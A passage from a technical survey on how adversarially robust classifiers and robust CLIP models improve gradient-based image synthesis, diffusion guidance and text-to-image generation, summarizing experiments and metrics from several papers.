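Another explanation treats a classifier as an implicit model of how probable each image is. Its class scores can be used to compute an energy for each image, which is lower the more probable the image is under the implicit model. *A Unified Contrastive Energy-based Model* (2022) used this idea to explain why adversarially trained networks can generate images. *Your Classifier Can Do More* (2025) compared the energies of clean and adversarial images and found that adversarial training moves adversarial images from high-energy regions to low-energy ones close to clean images.

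The energy account and the off-manifold account are compatible. The off-manifold theorem describes only the gradient at a natural image, while the energy account helps explain where a long optimization ends. If a robust network assigns low energy mainly to images near natural ones, optimization against it is more likely to end near the manifold.

Evidence also comes from privacy research on model inversion attacks, in which an attacker uses a classifier to reconstruct images resembling its private training data. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) reports that robustness predicts how much an attack can recover, and that the attack's gradients generally become more recognizable as the classifier becomes more robust. It suggests the account of Srinivas and colleagues as a possible reason. The gradient pictures come from a single attack run, so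 they illustrate the idea more than they test it.

### Starting from pure noise

*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) is the clearest exception. It examined 18 CIFAR-10 classifiers, from ordinary to highly robust. Each run started from uniform random noise, used gradient ascent to raise the log probability of one class, and stopped once the classifier was more than 90% confident.

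Almost all the results still looked like noise, even for robust classifiers. A network that classified 43% of test images correctly under attacks of 8/255 produced no recognizable pictures. One that classified 71% correctly produced recognizable horses, dogs and deer, but the other classes mostly still looked like noise.

Salvatore and colleagues explain this by the number of dimensions in the set of images that a network confidently assigns to a class. They estimated it from the variances $\lambda_j$ of many such images along their principal directions, as

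$$d = \frac{\big(\sum_j \lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}.$$

This number is 1 if all the variation lies in one direction. If the variation is equal in all directions, it equals the number of pixel values, which is 3,072 for CIFAR-10. It was about 10 for natural images of one class, about 3,060 for an ordinary network and about 250 for the most robust networks. In the 71% network, the classes that produced recognizable horses, dogs and deer had values of 140, 133 and 80. They think a set that fills nearly all the dimensions comes close to every possible image, which would explain why a small perturbation is enough to move an image into the set.

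The estimate depends partly on the starting point. Uniform noise varies equally in all 3,072 directions, so if a network becomes confident after a very small change, the final images keep nearly all of that variation. The high number for an ordinary network may therefore mostly reflect how little the image had to change. The lower numbers for robust networks are more informative because they mean the ascent removed much of the original noise.

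The two-dimensional example helps to reconcile these results with the successful drawings. After robust training the scorer is $0.8\,u$, and its gradient is parallel to the line of natural images. Following the gradient takes a cat at $(-1, 0)$ to a dog at $(1, 0)$, but it takes a noisy start at $(-1, 3)$ to $(1, 3)$, which has a dog's score and all the original noise. Following the gradient of a scorer that ignores off-manifold changes neither adds nor removes noise. With the most robust real networks it evidently does remove some, which the example is too simple to explain.

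The experiments on photographs fit this reading. The most robust network that Aggarwal and colleagues trained could change a photograph of one animal into another. It classified 47% of images correctly under attacks of 8/255, close to the 43% for the network that produced only noise, although the attacks differed in strength. Santurkar and colleagues also started close to natural images, from seeds that already had the average colours and correlations of the target class.

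## Guiding a diffusion model with a robust classifier

Optimizing an image against a robust classifier works well from a natural-looking starting image but often fails from pure noise. Adding a diffusion model may help, because it keeps the picture natural while the classifier only has to push it towards a class. Kawar, Ganz and Elad (2022), in *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance*, compared guiding a diffusion model with an adversarially trained classifier and with an ordinary one. The robust classifier gave slightly better pictures.

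### How classifier guidance works

Classifier guidance uses the same Bayes' rule formula as Ganz and colleagues, rearranged for a noisy image $x_t$ and a class $y$:

$$\nabla \log p(x_t \mid y) = \nabla \log p(x_t) + \nabla \log p(y \mid x_t).$$

A diffusion model estimates the first term and a classifier the second. Dhariwal and Nichol (2021), in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, turned this into a sampling rule. They multiply the normal distribution of an ordinary denoising step, with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, by the classifier's probability for $y$ and treat the logarithm of this probability as linear near $\mu$. The result is again a normal distribution, with a shifted mean:

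$$x_{t-1} \sim \mathcal{N}\big(\mu + s\,\Sigma\,\nabla_{x_t} \log p_\phi(y \mid x_t),\; \Sigma\big).$$

The derivation gives a guidance scale of $s = 1$. A larger $s$ roughly replaces the probability $p_\phi(y \mid x)$ with $p_\phi(y \mid x)^s$. If the classifier gives one image a probability of 0.9 and another 0.45, the first image's weight is twice the second's at $s = 1$ and $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ times the second's at $s = 10$. A high scale therefore concentrates the output on images with a high classifier probability, which reduces variety.

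Because $x_t$ is noisy, Dhariwal and Nichol trained the classifier on images with the same kinds of noise. In *Diffusion Classifier Guidance for Non-robust Classifiers*, Vaeth, Kumar and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier only on clean photographs of faces to recognize one yes-or-no attribute. When they then added noise to the images in 400 steps, its accuracy fell to chance before they had completed a quarter of the steps. They call a classifier trained on noisy images "robust", but that noise is random, not adversarial.

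On ImageNet at 256 by 256 pixels, Dhariwal and Nichol guided a diffusion model that did not receive the class label as input. At $s = 1$ the classifier gave the finished images a probability of around 50% for the intended class, but the images didn't look like that class. At $s = 10$ the probability rose to nearly 100% and the images matched the class. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID, lower is better) was 26.21 without guidance, 33.03 at $s = 1$ and 12.00 at $s = 10$. For a model that also received the class label, $s = 1$ worked best and reduced FID from 10.94 to 4.59.

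They concluded that one can raise the scale tenfold without producing adversarial examples, but their result at $s = 1$ makes this less reassuring. With exact gradients and small enough steps, $s = 1$ would already produce the right images. Instead, the classifier assigned a probability of about 50% to the intended class for images that did not show it, so it was making large errors on images it had helped to produce.

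### An attack on the metric?

Improvements in FID and Inception Score may not mean better pictures. Both metrics use a classifier called Inception, and guidance moves images along the gradient of another classifier. *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (Ho and Salimans, 2022) pointed out that this resembles a gradient-based adversarial attack. Adversarial examples often transfer between networks, so guidance might raise the metrics partly by misleading Inception.

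Kawar and colleagues replied that a robust classifier's gradients show recognizable features, so they can't be adversarial to the metrics. But Santurkar and colleagues' results suggest that a robust classifier's pictures can still get a higher Inception Score than their quality justifies. Using a robust classifier makes the objection less serious, but human judgments are still necessary.

### Accurate classifiers with wrong gradients

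Guidance also depends on something that ordinary training doesn't check. Training rewards a classifier for correct probabilities, whereas the sampler uses their gradients. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, showed how far the two can come apart. A classifier computes a raw score $f_i(x)$ for each class and converts the scores into probabilities:

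$$p_i(x) = \frac{e^{f_i(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}}.$$

Adding the same function $g(x)$ to every raw score multiplies the numerator and the denominator by $e^{g(x)}$, which cancels. The probabilities and the loss stay the same, but the gradient of each raw score changes by $\nabla g$, and $g$ can be any differentiable function.

Kawar and colleagues cite this proof as a reason to distrust ordinary guidance. The proof doesn't quite apply, because guidance uses the gradient of $\log p_i$, which also stays the same. Srinivas and Fleuret's second construction does apply. It adds a small, very rapid wave, such as $0.001 \sin(10{,}000\,x)$, to the loss for a class, which changes the loss by at most 0.001 but can change its slope by as much as 10.

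In *Provably Reliable Classifier Guidance via Cross-Entropy Control*, Sahu, Banerjee and Wu (2026) developed this idea into a theorem and tested it on an artificial two-class problem with 50 dimensions. They added waves to the correct probabilities, raising the waves' frequency while shrinking their size. In one series, the KL divergence between the correct probabilities and the classifier's fell from about 0.002 to 0.0000002, while the mean squared error of the guidance gradient stayed at about 0.343. In another, the KL divergence fell from about 0.02 to 0.002, while the gradient error rose from about 4 to 300.

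Sahu and colleagues also proved a bound on the gradient error of smooth classifiers. If the first and second derivatives of the classifier's log probability stay within limits that the true log probability also satisfies, an error of $\varepsilon^2$ in the probabilities leads to a squared gradient error of at most about $d\,\varepsilon$ for images with $d$ values, up to logarithmic factors and a factor that depends on the noise level. They therefore advise choosing guidance classifiers for smoothness as well as accuracy, but acknowledge that typical deep networks may not meet all their conditions.

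Adversarial training doesn't strictly solve the problem, although Kawar and colleagues argue that it does because its loss depends on the classifier's gradients through the attack. Adding $g$ to every raw score also leaves the attack unchanged, and a wave of height 0.001 changes the worst loss within the permitted set by at most 0.001. Adversarial training does penalize a slope that continues far enough for a small perturbation to raise the loss substantially. The theory therefore gives a good reason to want a smoother classifier, but only an experiment can show whether adversarial training produces one that guides better.

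### Training and testing the robust classifier

Kawar and colleagues trained a new robust classifier, because an existing one would not have been trained on the noise levels used in diffusion. They trained it on ImageNet at 128 by 128 pixels, with the same architecture as Dhariwal and Nichol's classifier. For each training image, they added noise at a random level and then searched for an adversarial perturbation of Euclidean length up to 0.5. The search took at most seven gradient steps and stopped as soon as the classifier made a mistake. Very noisy images are hard to classify even without an attack, and a full attack on every image could have made the task too hard for the classifier early in training. With early stopping, the classifier trains on many unattacked images at first and on harder ones as it improves.

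The perturbations were very small. A perturbation of length 0.5, spread evenly over an image's 49,152 values, changes each value by less than one of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. Even so, on natural photographs, the robust classifier's gradients showed the object more clearly and with less noise than the ordinary classifier's.

Kawar and colleagues then used both classifiers to guide Dhariwal and Nichol's diffusion model, which also received the class label. They generated 50,000 images with 250 denoising steps each. The precision and recall in the table are computed in the feature space of a neural network. Precision measures quality, as the share of generated images that fall within the region occupied by real ones. Recall measures diversity, as the share of real images that fall within the region occupied by generated ones.

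| Guidance | FID | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.91 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Ordinary classifier, $s = 0.5$ | 2.97 | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| Robust classifier, $s = 1$ | 2.85 | 0.82 | 0.56 |

Each classifier ran at the scale that gave it the best results. This makes the FID comparison fair but complicates the comparison of precision and recall, because a higher scale raises precision and lowers recall with any classifier. Kawar and colleagues also measured both at equal scales.

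| Scale | Precision, ordinary | Precision, robust | Recall, ordinary | Recall, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| 4 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.37 | 0.39 |

At every scale, the robust classifier did at least as well as the ordinary one on both measures. The loss of diversity in the main comparison therefore came from the higher scale, not from robustness. The robust classifier's advantage is small, though, and differences of 0.01 mean little, since the ordinary classifier's precision at $s = 0.5$ is 0.78 in one table and 0.77 in the other.

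For the survey, Kawar and colleagues drew 200 classes at random and generated two images for each, one with each classifier, from the same random seed. They asked people which image was more realistic and better matched the description, and allowed "same" as an answer. Of 5,018 answers, 40.4% favoured the robust classifier, 32.4% the ordinary one, and 27.2% neither. Excluding the "same" answers, about 55% favoured the robust classifier.

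The preference is clearer when counted by pair. Among raters who chose a side, the majority preferred the robust classifier's image in 61.5% of the 200 pairs and the ordinary classifier's in 31.5%. Chance alone would be very unlikely to produce such an uneven split. Where the ordinary classifier's image was clearly better, it usually had better lighting, colour saturation or focus.

The survey is the best evidence that the gain isn't limited to Inception's features. But it also compared the classifiers at different scales, and people may have preferred the sharper, more typical images that a higher scale produces. A survey at equal scales would separate the effect of scale from the effect of robustness.

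In a smaller experiment on CIFAR-10, guidance with either classifier barely improved FID. The diffusion model scored 7.67 without guidance, 7.62 with the ordinary classifier at its best scale and 7.58 with the robust one. Guidance could add little because the diffusion model was already conditioned on the class.

The gains were modest partly because the "ordinary" classifier had been trained on noisy images. Kaur and colleagues had found that such training already improves gradients, and Kawar and colleagues expected adversarial training to improve them further. Their experiment therefore compares two degrees of robustness, and is weaker evidence about replacing a scorer trained only on clean images with a robust one.

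The experiment guides the model toward ImageNet classes, whose labels are mostly reliable, so a better class gradient usually leads to a better picture of the class. The experiment doesn't test whether robustness helps with a preference scorer's visible biases.

### Guidance without a classifier

Ho and Salimans answered their own objection by removing the classifier. They trained one diffusion model to predict noise both with the class label $c$ and without it, by deleting the label from a random share of the training examples. At each sampling step they run the network both ways and combine the predictions:

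$$\tilde\epsilon = (1+w)\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t, c) - w\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t).$$

The difference between the two predictions is the label's effect, which the weight $w$ amplifies. If the predictions were perfect, Bayes' rule would make this equivalent to guidance by a classifier implicit in the diffusion model, but with real networks the combined prediction need not be the gradient of any classifier.

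On ImageNet at 128 by 128 pixels, this method reached an FID of 2.43 at $w = 0.3$ with 256 steps, better than guidance with either classifier in Kawar and colleagues' experiment. But each step runs the diffusion model twice, so Ho and Salimans considered 128 steps the fairer comparison for speed. With 128 steps, the FID was 3.04, slightly worse than ordinary classifier guidance. The result shows that one can improve the metrics without following a classifier's gradient, but it does not show how much of the gain from classifier guidance was adversarial.

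Without the classifier, images at $w = 3$ still had saturated colours, and variety still fell as the weight $w$ rose. Saturated colour therefore does not always mean that a generator has exploited a separate scorer.

Classifier-free guidance soon became standard. *Generative Models* (2026) lists GLIDE, DALL-E 2, Imagen and the Stable Diffusion series among the models that adopted it. *GLIDE* (2021) compared it with CLIP guidance for text prompts. CLIP guidance raised the CLIP score much further, but people preferred the classifier-free images for both quality and agreement with the prompt. Classifier-free guidance received Elo ratings of 82.7 for realism and 110.9 for agreement with the prompt, against −73.2 and 29.3 for CLIP guidance. The paper suggests that CLIP guidance was finding adversarial examples for the CLIP model that did the scoring, which is the metric-attack objection applied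 to CLIP.

### Off-the-shelf scorers

Classifier-free guidance works only for conditions that the diffusion model learned in training. To steer by a sketch, a face or a new set of classes, one still needs another network. Training-free guidance uses one that has only seen clean images. It estimates the finished image from the noisy one in a single step,

$$\hat x_0 = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\;\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}},$$

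where $\alpha_t$ is the share of signal in $x_t$, applies the network to $\hat x_0$, and backpropagates its loss through the diffusion model to $x_t$. This saves training a new classifier, but it also gives up the protection that training on noise provides.

Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Improving Training-free Loss-based Diffusion Guidance*, analysed that protection. If a loss never exceeds $C$ in size, its average over Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ can change by at most

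$$C\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi\sigma^2}}$$

per unit of distance, however erratic the original loss was. A classifier trained on noisy images approximates such an average. The limit doubles whenever the noise halves, so it offers least protection in the last denoising steps, when fine detail forms. Adversarial training still has an effect at low noise, which may be part of the reason Kawar and colleagues saw any improvement.

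Shen and colleagues guided an ImageNet diffusion model with a ResNet-50 trained on clean images. In one example with the target "indigo bird", the guidance failed even though the loss became low. They then generated images using only the gradients of one classifier at a time, taking 1,000 steps from a random background. An adversarially trained classifier and one trained on noisy images both produced something recognizable as the target bird, but the clean-image ResNet-50 did not.

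Their remedy is to average the gradient over ten copies of $\hat x_0$, each randomly shifted, resized, recoloured or partly covered. The averaged ResNet-50 gradient began to show the target's colour and shape. Adding Gaussian noise instead would require far too many copies, because an image has so many independent values.

Shen and colleagues combined the averaging with a better choice of step size and compared the result with FreeDoM, the method they had built on. FID fell from 46.13 to 41.25 for faces guided by text, and from 52.18 to 41.26 for faces guided by sketches. On ImageNet, they guided with one CLIP model and scored the images with a larger one, to avoid rewarding adversarial images. The score rose from 25.9 to 27.7, although the two CLIP models may share weaknesses. These figures don't show how much the averaging contributed, because the step size changed too. Shen and colleagues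 acknowledge that adversarial gradients "cannot be fully eliminated without training".

Vaeth and colleagues instead averaged gradients over time. Applying their clean-image classifier to $\hat x_0$ restored most of its accuracy on noisy faces, but its gradients still changed more from step to step than those of the classifier trained on noisy images. A moving average over many steps made them about as stable, at least at the lower noise levels. Stable gradients can still be wrong, because averaging keeps any misleading pattern that points the same way at every step.

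*Not All Prediction Targets Keep Training-Free Diffusion Guidance on the Manifold* (Lee and Lee, 2026) argues that the choice of diffusion model matters too. If the noisy image is $x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,\epsilon$, a model that predicts the noise has to divide by $1-t$ to recover the clean image, which multiplies its error by $t/(1-t)$. At $t = 0.9$ this factor is 9, compared with 0.9 for a model that predicts the difference $\epsilon - x_0$. A model that predicts the clean image directly has no such factor. A robust scorer wouldn't correct this error, because it arises before the scorer receives the image.

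In an artificial test with points near two crossed lines in 512 dimensions, 93.3% of the guided samples stayed near the lines when the model predicted clean data, compared with 21.5% when it predicted the difference and 0.5% when it predicted noise. Lee and Lee then guided large image models towards 143 bird species, using one classifier for guidance and another for evaluation. At an accuracy of about 26.6%, the FID between the generated images and real photographs of the intended species was 32.9 for a model that predicts clean images and 38.1 for one that predicts noise. These two models also differ in size and in whether they work on pixels or compressed images, so the artificial test gives clearer evidence about the cause.

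The bird experiment also shows that accuracy alone can fail to reveal a difference in image quality, even when it is measured with a separate classifier. Lee and Lee found that only two of 17 recent papers on training-free guidance used a measure that could detect images that score well on a classifier but don't resemble real ones.

Guidance with adversarially trained classifiers is still used occasionally. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) adopts Kawar and colleagues' approach and gives the same reason, that robust gradients are harder to manipulate and closer to human perception. Its classifier needs its own adversarial training, a step that off-the-shelf guidance was meant to avoid.

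## Generating images from CLIP alone, ordinary and robust

Optimizing an image against a classifier can only produce pictures of the classes the classifier was trained on. CLIP scores an image against any caption, so optimizing against it could in principle produce whatever a prompt describes, without a generator. With ordinary CLIP, changing the pixels to raise the similarity to a prompt mostly produces noise. From 2021, people got pictures from it by limiting what the optimization could change. Ganz and Elad later made robust versions of CLIP that can produce recognizable scenes when the pixels are optimized directly, although the pictures fall well short of a good diffusion model's.

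### One search with two versions of CLIP

Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, ran the plainest version of this experiment, which they call text inversion. They started from a grey image with faint noise and used gradient ascent, for 500 steps, to maximize

$$\cos\big(\phi(x),\, \psi(t)\big),$$

where $\phi$ is CLIP's image encoder, $\psi$ its text encoder and $t$ the prompt. The image could move at most a Euclidean distance of 100 from the start. Spread evenly over an image of 224 by 224 pixels, that is about 66/255 per value, which is ample for drawing a picture.

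Searching with ordinary CLIP produced mainly noise, while the same search with adversarially trained CLIP produced clearly recognizable subjects, including famous paintings and public figures.

Croce and colleagues used two kinds of adversarial training, both on ImageNet photographs with changes of up to 4/255 per value. TeCoA trains the image encoder to match each perturbed photograph to the name of its class. FARE needs no text or labels. It minimizes

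$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \big\|\phi_{\text{orig}}(x) - \phi(x+\delta)\big\|_2^2,$$

so that a perturbed photograph keeps the embedding (CLIP's list of numbers) that the original network gave the clean one. Both kinds led to recognizable pictures. FARE's training contains no captions and no names of painters, so the network's knowledge of famous paintings must come largely from the original CLIP. Adversarial training seems to have made that knowledge reachable by gradient ascent.

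Starting from a nearly uniform grey image probably helps too, because the search has little noise to remove. Salvatore and colleagues' robust classifiers mostly failed when the search began from strong noise.

Asperti (2026), in *On the Separation of Human and AI-Generated Images in CLIP Embedding Space*, measured how small a pixel change is enough to move an image's embedding in ordinary CLIP. Human and AI-generated paintings separate along the main directions in which their CLIP embeddings vary. Asperti searched for small changes to AI-generated paintings that would move their embeddings along the first of these directions. In four examples, no pixel value changed by more than 0.049 on a scale from 0 to 1 (about 12/255), and the changes were almost imperceptible. The embeddings moved by between 0.21 and 0.47, where the largest possible distance between two embeddings is 2. The search targeted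 a direction rather than a prompt, but moving an embedding this way also changes its similarity to any caption whose embedding has a component along that direction.

### Curves, augmentations and latent codes

The early systems kept ordinary CLIP and made it harder for the search to reach such patterns. *CLIPDraw* (Frans, Soros and Witkowski, 2021) replaced pixels with Bézier curves, which are smooth strokes defined by a few control points. The search adjusts each stroke's control points, thickness, colour and transparency, and a differentiable renderer turns the strokes into an image for CLIP. With 256 strokes of at most five control points each, the search adjusts at most 3,840 numbers instead of 150,528 pixel values.

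CLIPDraw also uses random augmentations. At each step it makes eight copies of the drawing, shifts the perspective of each one, then crops and resizes it, and adds up the copies' similarities to the prompt. Frans and colleagues explained that without augmentation such methods often yield "adversarial images that fulfill the numerical objective but are unrecognizable to humans".

In their comparison, only strokes combined with augmentations reliably gave recognizable drawings. Strokes without augmentations scored high but looked like nonsense, so having few numbers to adjust did not by itself stop the search from exploiting CLIP. Pixels with augmentations gave interesting textures but no coherent arrangement of colours and shapes.

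The invented linear scorer from earlier shows why augmentations help. Its best invisible pattern matches the sign of every weight and raises the score by 3.1. If the signs vary independently from pixel to pixel, shifting the image sideways by one pixel destroys the match, and the pattern then typically changes the score by only 0.0035. The search can instead optimize one pattern for many positions, but with 100 equally likely shifts, the best such pattern raises the score by only about 0.25 on average. CLIP's response to a large shape, however, stays much the same after a small shift.

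Lettering also survives small shifts, so augmentations don't prevent it. For the prompt "Yeti taking a selfie", CLIPDraw drew letters resembling "Yeti" in a corner of the picture. Black and colleagues saw the same shortcut with LLaVA.

VQGAN+CLIP restricts the search with a network that has already learned what pictures look like. A VQGAN is an image compressor. Its encoder turns a picture into a grid of vectors and replaces each one with the nearest entry in a learned codebook, and its decoder turns the grid back into pixels. Crowson, Biderman and colleagues (2022), in *VQGAN-CLIP*, kept both networks fixed and searched over the vectors $z$, taking 400 gradient steps on

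$$L_{\text{CLIP}} + \alpha\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} z_i^2.$$

The first term, averaged over many augmented crops of the image, falls as the crops get closer to the prompt in CLIP's embedding space. The second penalizes large vectors. Even with the decoder, an unconstrained search produced unstructured pictures. Augmentations made them more coherent but often left patches of unwanted texture, which the penalty reduced.

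Crowson and colleagues asked people to rate from 1 to 5 how well pictures matched 12 prompts. VQGAN+CLIP averaged 4.6, the CLIP-guided version of GLIDE 3.3, minDALL-E (a small public imitation of DALL-E) 2.7 and the classifier-free version of GLIDE 2.3. VQGAN+CLIP's pictures were unselected, while each rival's was the best of five. But the team chose the prompts from its own experience with such models, and it could test only the smaller GLIDE models that OpenAI had released. With the full model, GLIDE's developers found that the classifier-free version did better than the CLIP-guided one.

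In another check that did not involve CLIP, the team made six pictures in the styles of well-known artists and ran each through Google's reverse image search. Every time, the most similar image was a real painting by that artist. The method was slow, taking 188 seconds per picture on a V100 graphics card, compared with about 10 for GLIDE.

Researchers still run searches of this kind. *Highly Compressed Tokenizer Can Generate Without Training* (2025) starts from random codes of a newer image compressor and optimizes them for similarity to the prompt. *What do we learn from inverting CLIP models?* (2024) returns to optimizing pixels, with augmentations, penalties on the image and a resolution that rises from 64 to 224 during the search. *Implicit Inversion turns CLIP into a Decoder* (D’Orazio, Briglia and colleagues, 2025) represents the image with a small network and builds it from coarse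 to fine. It does not change CLIP's weights, but it still relies partly on robustness because it starts from an "adversarially robust initialization".

### Fine-tuning CLIP on perturbed images

If augmentations and strokes compensate for bad gradients, better gradients should make them less necessary. Ganz and Elad tested this with CLIPAG, an adversarially fine-tuned CLIP. For each captioned training image, they used five gradient steps to find a perturbation, of Euclidean length up to 1.5, that lowers the image's similarity to its caption. They then updated the image encoder to match the perturbed image to its own caption and not to the others in the batch.

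Ganz and Elad kept the text encoder $\psi$ frozen, which saved computation and gave the image encoder a fixed target. A perturbation of length 1.5, spread evenly over the image, changes each value by about 1/255, much less than is allowed in most research on robustness. They chose this limit because heavy adversarial training on limited hardware might have destroyed much of what CLIP had learned, and because Aggarwal and colleagues had found that slight robustness is enough to align a classifier's gradients.

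They started from a copy of CLIP with the ViT-B/32 architecture, a transformer that splits the image into patches of 32 by 32 pixels, and trained it on captioned images from four public collections. Before this training, its input gradients were meaningless and showed the outlines of the patches. Randomized smoothing reduced the blockiness and improved the gradients a little, and adversarial training improved them more.

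Ganz and Elad then replaced ordinary CLIP with CLIPAG in CLIPDraw and made drawings for 100 prompts. An aesthetic predictor similar to LAION's, trained on human ratings of photographs, scored each drawing. In the table, "preferred" is the share of prompts for which this predictor, not a person, gave that version the higher score. Two other CLIP networks measured each drawing's similarity to its prompt. The retrieval columns give the share of drawings for which these networks picked the right prompt out of all 100.

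| Scorer in CLIPDraw | Augmentations | Aesthetic score | Preferred | Similarity (ConvNeXt) | Retrieval (ConvNeXt) | Similarity (ViT-H/14) | Retrieval (ViT-H/14) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | No | 3.70 | 22% | 27.1 | 2% | 18.1 | 1% |
| CLIPAG | No | 3.98 | 78% | 32.1 | 19% | 26.3 | 32% |
| CLIP | Yes | 4.14 | 34% | 35.4 | 31% | 31.6 | 70% |
| CLIPAG | Yes | 4.31 | 66% | 36.0 | 52% | 32.0 | 72% |

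Guessing would pick the right prompt 1% of the time, so other CLIP networks did essentially no better than chance on the drawings that ordinary CLIP produced without augmentations. The patterns that raised ordinary CLIP's own score had little effect on theirs. They did better than chance on CLIPAG's drawings, so robust training evidently steered the search towards features that other networks recognize.

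Augmentations nevertheless helped more than robustness did. Ordinary CLIP with augmentations beat CLIPAG without them in every comparable column. With augmentations, the benefit of robustness is harder to measure. ConvNeXt's retrieval rose from 31% to 52%, but ViT-H/14's rose only from 70% to 72%, a difference of two drawings.

Replacing CLIPDraw's original model with CLIPAG may also have changed more than robustness. CLIPDraw was built around OpenAI's CLIP, while CLIPAG was fine-tuned from a CLIP model trained on different images, from the LAION-2B collection. Running CLIPDraw with that LAION-2B model before its adversarial training would isolate the effect of that training.

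In VQGAN+CLIP, the average similarity measured by ViT-H/14 rose only slightly, from 33.4 to 34.3, on 100 captions from MS-COCO, a collection of captioned everyday photographs. Ganz and Elad also tried CLIPStyler, which restyles a photograph to match a text and normally needs a separate network. Without that network, ordinary CLIP failed completely and CLIPAG gave much better pictures, but they reported no scores for this test.

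### Drawing without a generator

CLIPAG can also optimize pixels directly. To choose a starting image, Ganz and Elad fitted a simple statistical model to photographs shrunk to 16 by 16 pixels, drew several blurry samples for each of 200 object classes, enlarged them, and kept the one that CLIP rated closest to the prompt. They then took 1,000 gradient steps with random augmentations. The early steps produced most of the large features, and the later steps mainly added detail. Starting from Gaussian noise also produced meaningful images.

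On the same 100 MS-COCO captions, these pictures reached a similarity of 36.8, higher than VQGAN+CLIP with either scorer. On 30,000 pictures, their Inception Score was 18.7, slightly above the 17.9 of the original DALL-E, which has 80 times as many weights. But their FID of 42.3 was worse than DALL-E's 27.5 and GLIDE's 12.2. Santurkar and colleagues had found the same disagreement between the two metrics in pictures from a robust classifier, where the Inception Score also overstated their quality.

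Adversarial training left visible shortcuts in CLIPAG's pictures too. The pictures tended to be colourful and cartoonish, which Ganz and Elad suspected raised the FID. Some also contained attempts to spell words from the prompt, such as "fiesta" and "tower". When Ganz and Elad repeated the training with a convolutional network instead of a transformer, the colours became significantly more saturated.

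### Training CLIP on its own failures

CLIPAG trains the network to keep a good picture's score high under perturbations that would lower it. This training does not correct the opposite error, a high score for a bad picture, which reward hacking exploits. Ganz and Elad (2024), in *Text-to-Image Generation Via Energy-Based CLIP*, therefore added a second objective and named the result CLIP-JEM.

During training, they repeatedly use the current network to make pictures. Each one starts as uniform noise, and 50 gradient steps raise its similarity to a caption. The network then learns to give these pictures a low similarity to the caption and the real photograph a high one. For a caption $t_k$ with real photograph $x_k$, the added loss is roughly

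$$-\log \frac{e^{s(x_k,\,t_k)}}{\sum_j e^{s(x_j,\,t_k)} + \sum_j e^{s(\tilde x_j,\,t_k)}},$$

where $s$ is the scaled cosine similarity, the $x_j$ are the real images in the batch and the $\tilde x_j$ the ones that the network has just produced. The total loss is the adversarial loss plus 0.1 times this one. As in Mao and colleagues' Adv-GRPO, the scorer learns from whatever currently exploits it, but here this happens before anyone uses the scorer to train a generator.

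"JEM" stands for joint energy model, after the energy view of classifiers. Ganz and Elad define the probability of an image and caption as proportional to $e^{\cos(\phi(x),\psi(t))}$. Taken literally, this can't describe realistic pictures, because a cosine lies between −1 and 1. The best image could be at most $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times as probable as the worst, and nearly every sample would be noise. CLIP-JEM climbs towards the distribution's peaks instead of sampling from it. This fits a limitation that Ganz and Elad report, that pictures for the same prompt look much alike.

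CLIP-JEM generates a picture in 50 steps from uniform noise, with no augmentations. The table compares 30,000 pictures for MS-COCO captions. To measure the effect of the added loss, Ganz and Elad trained a larger CLIPAG with the same settings as the large CLIP-JEM. A ViT-B/32 CLIP network measured the similarity to the caption. The figures for the other generators come from their own papers, which did not always include a similarity.

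| Method | Weights (millions) | FID | CLIP similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPAG, large, no augmentations | 200 | 82.0 | 30.3 |
| CLIPAG, large, with augmentations | 200 | 47.6 | 33.4 |
| CLIP-JEM, ViT-B/32 | 88 | 68.3 | 34.5 |
| CLIP-JEM, ConvNeXt base | 88 | 34.8 | 31.6 |
| CLIP-JEM, ConvNeXt large | 200 | 26.7 | 31.7 |
| CLIP-JEM, ConvNeXt XXL | 846 | 23.4 | 33.5 |
| Latent diffusion, no guidance | 1,450 | 23.3 | – |
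| Latent diffusion, with guidance | 1,450 | 12.6 | – |
| GLIDE | 6,000 | 12.2 | – |

The added loss reduced FID from 82.0 to 26.7 for the same architecture without augmentations, a far larger improvement than augmentations gave CLIPAG. In a shorter training run, the added loss produced nothing meaningful without the adversarial loss, which alone gave meaningful but unrealistic pictures, so the realism depended on both.

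The largest CLIP-JEM roughly matches an unguided latent diffusion model, the design behind Stable Diffusion. With guidance, the same diffusion model has about half the FID. The diffusion models in the table date from 2022 or earlier, so the gap to current generators is probably wider.

On T2I-CompBench, which tests prompts with several objects and attributes, the largest version of CLIP-JEM averaged 0.400, against 0.368 for Stable Diffusion 2 and 0.414 for the same model with an add-on designed for such prompts. CLIP-JEM scored higher than plain Stable Diffusion 2 on colour, shape and texture, which the benchmark scores with a network that answers questions about the picture. On spatial relations, which it scores with an object detector, CLIP-JEM got 0.084 against 0.134. Ganz and Elad attribute the low spatial score to a known weakness of CLIP, which robust training doesn't repair.

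### CLIP-JEM as a guide and as an evaluator

Ganz and Elad also used CLIP-JEM to steer a diffusion model that takes no text. At each of 25 denoising steps, they estimated the clean image and moved the estimate along the gradient of its similarity to the prompt. The pictures followed the text, but Ganz and Elad showed only examples and did not compare scores. With CLIPDraw and VQGAN+CLIP, CLIP-JEM without augmentations produced pictures comparable to those from ordinary CLIP with augmentations, again judged by eye. Leaving out augmentations would avoid processing many views at every step.

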